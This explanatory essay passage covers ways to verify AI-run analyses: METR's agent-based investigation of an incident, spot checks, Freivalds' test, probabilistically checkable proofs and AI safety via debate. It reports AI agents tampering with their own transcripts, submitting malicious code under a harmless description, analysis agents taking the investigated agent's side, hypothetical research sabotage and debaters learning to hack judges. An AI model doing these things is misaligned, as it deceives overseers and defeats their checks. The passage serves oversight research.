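The investigators therefore gave the vast majority of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents often managed nested trees of other agents. In each of twelve sweeps, the model went through every transcript in sections, looking for a particular kind of behaviour. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up the findings. The sweeps correspond to the leaf calls in the contract run, and the write-ups to the merge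 calls.

The investigators read many messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts. The analysis agents had picked out most of those parts, though some were random. METR says checking was hard because a message or snippet of reasoning made little sense without a lot of surrounding context. The agents' reports also came to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from some sweeps, and they write that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

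Random checks worked well when the question was about a large share and had a clear answer. On the second visit, the investigators checked whether their 285 or so transcripts covered most of the attack. They drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and an analysis agent could trace only 3 of the 15 to an author in the set. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced 6. Either result indicated a large gap, and OpenAI then supplied a far more complete set.

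On the third visit, an analysis agent traced 99 of 100 random messages to a definite or likely author in the larger set of agents. METR concludes that the agents in this set wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The sample alone supports a figure of just over 95 per cent, and only if the analysis agent traced the 99 messages correctly.

The team also checked the times it had reconstructed for the agents' actions against the true times of 20 actions, which OpenAI supplied. The reconstructed times were right to within a few minutes. METR's account of its methods describes no comparable sample, checked by people, for the twelve sweeps. Such a sample would have shown how often the model's verdicts were wrong and let the team correct for those errors, as the lawyers did for their judge, at least for common kinds of behaviour.

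Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A first sweep for deception missed that agents had tampered with their own transcripts, so that the record showed false commands or results. A later sweep found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent. That sweep still missed several cases the investigators knew about, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher.

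Someone who checks a verdict against an altered transcript may approve a false verdict. The contract run does not have this problem, because a lawyer can settle a doubt by reading the contract. The investigators found only alterations that were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

A second opinion from the same model did not correct a misleading account. An agent under investigation had submitted harmful code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it replied that the first one might have overstated the concern. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation were running on GPT-5.6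 Sol.

The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have detected it. They also thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But no team could have read the material in the time available, and the models let the investigators understand the incident far faster than they could have alone.

After the first visit, METR declined to draw confident conclusions because it didn't know how complete its data were. In the final report, it merged two categories of messages in its charts because the model could not reliably tell them apart. The sweeps found only a few, mostly weak, signs that agents had tried to deceive people, but METR warns that the sweeps could have missed much clearer cases, especially if there were only a few.

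## What can expose an error that random checks miss?

A random check finds an error only if it samples the call that contains the error. A test of the whole result can avoid that limit, because one wrong number anywhere can make the test fail. Such tests suit exact arithmetic best, and one of the simplest is a check on matrix multiplication that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

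### A million numbers in ten rounds

Suppose someone multiplies two matrices (grids of numbers), A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims that the product is C. Each of C's million entries combines a row of A with a column of B. If exactly one entry is wrong, checking 300 entries at random has a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it.

Freivalds' test tosses a coin for each column of C and adds up the columns whose coins land heads, giving one sum for each row. The coins form a list r of ones and zeros, so the sums are C × r. The tester then works out what the sums should be by multiplying B by r and then A by the result, and compares the two lists. If C is right, they always match.

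For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but C has 51 instead of 50. If only the second coin is heads, the sums from C are 22 and 51. The other calculation gives B × r = (6, 8) and then A × (6, 8) = (22, 50), which exposes the error. If only the first coin is heads, both calculations give 19 and 43, so the check misses the error.

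A single wrong entry therefore has a one-in-two chance of showing up in each round. Several errors might cancel, but the chance of detecting them never falls below a half. This is because, with all the other coins fixed, turning over the coin for a column that contains an error changes the mismatch, so at most one side of that coin can hide the errors. Ten rounds with fresh coins all miss with probability at most 1/2^10, so they detect an error at least 99.9 per cent of the time. To find a single wrong entry that often by checking entries at random, the tester would have to check 999,000 of the million. Each round takes about three million multiplications, while redoing the product in the ordinary way takes a billion.

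The test needs a second, quick way to compute the same sums from A and B alone. The lawyers could toss a coin for every contract and add up the amounts for those that came up heads, but they could check that sum only by reading those contracts.

### Proofs that spread an error

In the early 1990s, computer scientists showed how to rewrite the record of any exactly specified computation so that it has a similar property. The rewritten record is called a probabilistically checkable proof.

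One common construction uses polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. The degree of a polynomial is its highest power of x, and two different polynomials of degree at most k agree at no more than k points. Suppose a computation has 1,000 steps. Software can find a polynomial of degree at most 999 that equals the result of step 1 at x = 1, the result of step 2 at x = 2, and so on, then record its value at a million points. If one step had a different result, the new polynomial would match the old one at no more than 999 of those points, so at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded values would change.

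The checker has no correct polynomial to compare against, so the proof also turns the rules of the computation into equations that the values must satisfy. A record that breaks a rule at one step then fails the equations at most points. Further tests check that the values come from a low-degree polynomial. In the best-known result of this kind, the PCP theorem, the checker reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is, and rejects a false claim at least half the time. As with Freivalds' test, repeating the check can make the chance of a miss as small as needed.

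Writing these equations requires an exact rule for every step, such as "add the two previous numbers". An instruction like "decide whether this wording lets the supplier leave after a merger" is not exact enough. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that proofs of this more powerful kind would need to "read the code" behind human judgement, which they consider implausible. A model's internal arithmetic does follow exact rules, which made the IMMACULATE audits possible, but a proof about the arithmetic doesn't show that the model read a contract correctly.

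Recent work combines exact steps with steps that need judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives proofs for computations that also query an oracle, which can represent a person. The computation must be robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) defines the same condition.

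Robustness is the margin from the election audits, as a share of the answers. A question with a wide margin, such as whether more than 1,000 contracts have the clause, counts as robust. The lawyers' sample was already large enough to answer that question, so the proof adds assurance only about the exact steps that combine the answers. The proof does almost nothing to help find a single unlimited penalty.

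### Saving the outputs before the draw

A cheaper precaution is to finalize every output before anyone knows which calls the lawyers will check. The software saves all 102,041 outputs and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It gives the buyer the hash before anyone draws the random numbers. The election auditors in Merced similarly posted their readings of the ballots before the audit.

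Without this step, a supplier who learns which 300 calls are in the sample can correct only those. An honest team can also mislead itself, because models often give different answers to the same request. If the lawyers rerun a call, they may be checking an answer that never entered the total.

Saving the outputs and their hash makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't make the sample any more likely to include the $400 million contract. The hash also doesn't show whether an answer is correct.

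### Planting contracts with known answers

A direct test of 90 per cent recall needed 29 contracts with the clause, which took about 2,900 random draws to find. The lawyers can instead plant 29 such contracts in the archive before the run starts. If they plant 299 and the run flags them all, the result supports a recall of at least 99 per cent.

Planted items can also test merge calls. The lawyers might plant a contract for a very large sum and search the final text for it, without reading the inputs in between. A colleague can also test the lawyers by slipping some wrong outputs in among the 300 they are checking. The share of these planted errors they catch estimates d, the detection rate that every bound on the error rate depends on.

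These figures apply only to clauses like the planted ones. Suppose the lawyers plant 100 clauses and the run finds 90 of them, along with 1,800 real ones. If real clauses are as easy to find as planted ones, the archive contains about 2,000 real clauses. If the real ones use stranger wording and the run finds only 60 per cent of them, there are 3,000. The lawyers can't plant wording they haven't thought of, and that may well be the wording the model misses. A model might also treat a planted contract differently if it looks artificial.

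Planted items must be removed before the buyer sees the answer. Code can subtract them from a count, but in a free-text synthesis, a large invented contract may push a real risk out of the summary. The lawyers would then have to rerun the merge calls without the invented contract.

### Running the job again with a different split

The double-counted amendments were the hardest error to find by checking calls, because every call was correct. A second run that splits the work differently could expose it. If the first run batched the contracts by file number and the second batches them by supplier, an amendment and its original will usually reach the same merge call, which may count them as one deal. The second total would then be up to 3,000 deals lower, and the lawyers would know something was wrong before reading any contracts.

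This doubles the computation but takes little human time when the answer is a number. Two free-text syntheses, however, will always differ in wording, so someone has to decide which differences point to a mistake and which come only from the new grouping.

Disagreement between the runs is stronger evidence of an error than agreement is of correctness. Splitting the task differently in the second run can expose faults in the plan and in the merging. But if both runs use the same model and instruction, it is unlikely to expose errors that the calls handling the individual pieces make in both runs.

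When two runs use the same tree but reach different totals, the lawyer can find a cause by checking at most three merge calls and one leaf call. The lawyer first compares the 40 inputs to the last merge call. If the runs disagree about one of them, the lawyer compares the 50 inputs to the merge call that produced it, then does the same one level down. This leads to either a contract that the two runs read differently or a merge call that gave different results from identical inputs. The lawyer settles that one point, though the runs may differ in other places too.

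### An opponent who points to the error

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using disagreement of this kind to oversee AI. In debate, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. The attacker picks the part of the argument it considers weakest, and the defender breaks that part into smaller claims. They repeat this until one claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the verdict on that claim decides the debate. The person checks one path through the tree of claims instead of a random sample.

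An early experiment showed that choosing what a judge sees can make it much more accurate. The judge, an image classifier, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent of the time when two debating programs chose them.

In the contract run, debate would help most where random checks give the weakest support for an answer. Suppose the run reports that no contract carries an unlimited penalty. If an opponent names a contract and a clause number as a counterexample, a lawyer can check the clause in ten minutes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a software example. The attacker claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the defender traces the function step by step until the only dispute left is which version of a library the live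 system uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) compare a debate to a game of Go. One game follows a single line of play through an enormous tree of possible moves, but if both players are strong, the result is evidence about the whole tree. In theory, a judge with modest computing power could use perfect debaters to settle any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory and unlimited time. Real debaters are not perfect. For example, an attacker that misreads a contract the same way the defender does will not object to the error.

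### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Sometimes an attacker knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported this problem after experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

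Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time on ordinary computers. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors. It picks a number X and supports the claim with two statements, that no prime factor is below X and that none is above X.

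Both debaters know that at least one statement is false. The honest one can't say which, because a debater that could reliably identify false statements could use them to narrow the search for a factor. If the honest debater guesses a range, the dishonest one splits that range again. After many splits, almost every statement about a small range is true, so the judge is very unlikely to see a false one.

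The honest debater can offer its own argument, that the quick test identifies the number as composite and the test is proven to work. But the dishonest debater can give the same reply, that some step must be wrong although it doesn't know which. Every step that the judge examines in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat a debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Even half-finished honest arguments contained about 30 statements, and to side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of the final statements, which is probably too much to expect of a judge.

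They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, so the opponent can find the error only by working out whether A is true. The debater then splits both assertions in the same way, using new statements.

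Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, and twenty produce about a million, with one false assertion in each case. A sample of 300 from that million would include the false assertion 0.03 per cent of the time, the same chance as finding the wrong matrix entry by looking at 300 entries. Freivalds' test does not help here because the assertions are in ordinary language.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may justify trust in an argument only when a random search would find its flaws. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't rest on either kind of argument. They expect iterated amplification to face the same difficulty, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and telling that split from a good one may require examining the whole tree of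 subquestions.

### Putting a probability on every step

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, but this gives up most of the saving that debate offers. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, instead removes the need to locate the flaw. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely it thinks a "yes" is.
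2. The prover breaks the question into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and bets that the figure is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next question.
5. At the bottom, human judgement settles the last subclaim, and the prover wins or loses by the size of the estimator's error.

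The prover can also win partway through if the estimator's probabilities in one round are inconsistent with those in the previous round. The stakes grow with each round, so an estimator caught late loses more than it gained by bluffing earlier.

Suppose the dishonest prover in the factoring trick divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor isn't in it. The estimator can't tell which claim is false, so it gives each a 99.9 per cent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. This is consistent with its initial estimate that the number has factors. If the prover bets that 99.9 per cent is too low for one of the claims, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. On average it gains nothing, because it can't find the false claim either.

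But a dishonest estimator can treat a correct argument the same way. Suppose an honest prover offers 1,000 steps that are all true and all necessary. The estimator again gives each step 99.9 per cent and insists that exactly one is false. The prover knows that every step is true, but it wins only 0.001 whichever step it bets on. The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small doubts about the steps can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

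Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose a claim holds if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the claim would require at least a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all studies) to be wrong, so ρ is 4. An estimator that assigns the claim zero probability must then misstate the probability that some study is right by at least 0.25, and the prover can win that much by betting on that study.

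The value of ρ varies greatly among the questions about the contracts. In the table, each question counts as a single step with one subclaim per contract.

| Claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 contracts have the clause (the run found 2,000) | 1,000 of the 2,000 flagged | 2 |
| More than 1,000 contracts have the clause (the run found 1,020) | 20 of the 1,020 flagged | 51 |
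| No contract carries an unlimited penalty | 1 of the 100,000 | 100,000 |

The main theorem shows that, in a debate with d levels, an honest prover receives an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim. For any prover that answers only a fraction q of questions correctly, some estimator limits its average reward to q/ρ^(d+1) plus a small allowance. Training the prover on this reward should therefore push it towards correct answers. Unstable arguments lose even if they are correct, so instability causes useful answers to be rejected but doesn't cause false ones to be accepted.

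The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a particular answer may still be wrong. The estimator may also need a lot of computation, because the one in the proof grows in size with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For a merge call with 50 inputs, that factor is about 10^45, so the method is practical only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, since the construction needs the right answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the current authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

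### A sample weighted by what matters

Li and colleagues, who include those three, simplified the protocol in October 2026. The prover now splits its claim into subclaims and answers each one. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If this sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent draws one subclaim at random, giving higher probability to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

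If the prover's claim is false, each draw lands on a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, so a debate with d levels catches the error with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Suppose there are three levels, each subclaim depends on a majority of 99 others, and ρ is 4 throughout. One debate then catches a false answer at least one time in 64, and running about 190 debates raises the chance of catching it to 95 per cent. The full tree has 99³, or nearly a million, final claims.

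This is also a spot check, but it targets the pieces that matter and rejects any argument that a single piece could overturn. Unlike the 2025 protocol, it gives a guarantee for each question, and each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does. But if 50 of 99 papers support a claim, ρ is 50, and a limit of 4 on ρ would reject the argument even if all 50 papers were right.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. A checker that is right at least 95 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d such judgements, which is 90,000 for the claim about unlimited penalties. This total includes judgements the opponent uses in its own search, so it doesn't rule out having a model read all 100,000 contracts and show a lawyer the one that matters. But a person or model still has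 to read them, and if a model does, the answer is only as good as its imitation of a lawyer.

### What a debate safety case still lacks

Developers would need more than a theorem before relying on debate. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a paper, and starts afresh. A version of the model trained to check papers debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate.

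The argument has four parts: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, good play means mostly honest answers, the agent stays honest while in use because training continues, and the remaining errors are too few to do serious harm. The last part depends on Christiano's low-stakes setting, and Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every remaining error. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session and 0.1 per cent of them are bad, it takes about ten bad actions. The argument holds only if effective sabotage requires comfortably more than ten and the agent can't spread its sabotage over several sessions.

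Several pieces are missing. A model might avoid good arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Human judges must also be free of large systematic errors, because training averages out random mistakes but not shared biases. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. They also need the arguments to be stable, but they leave the space for evidence of this blank. Prover-estimator debate has a further gap because a debater can use a term in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere. Barnes and Christiano had earlier dealt with this by saving a copy of the debater at each statement, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no information about which branch the debate has followed, so it can't adjust the term's meaning to fit that branch.

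They do not consider the argument strong with current techniques. The experiments they review show that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as a text only the debaters can read. This benefit had not appeared when the judge had the same information or nearly so. Most of the tests used one set of reading questions and simple debates only a few levels deep.

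The 2026 papers on prover-estimator debate and its successor are theoretical and test neither protocol on language models. Li and colleagues point to one large-scale use of a similar idea in mathematics, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. A July 2026 research update linked from Barnes and Christiano's post covers training models in debate games. According to its title, proposals became more accurate "alongside Judge Hacking", which suggests the debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge.
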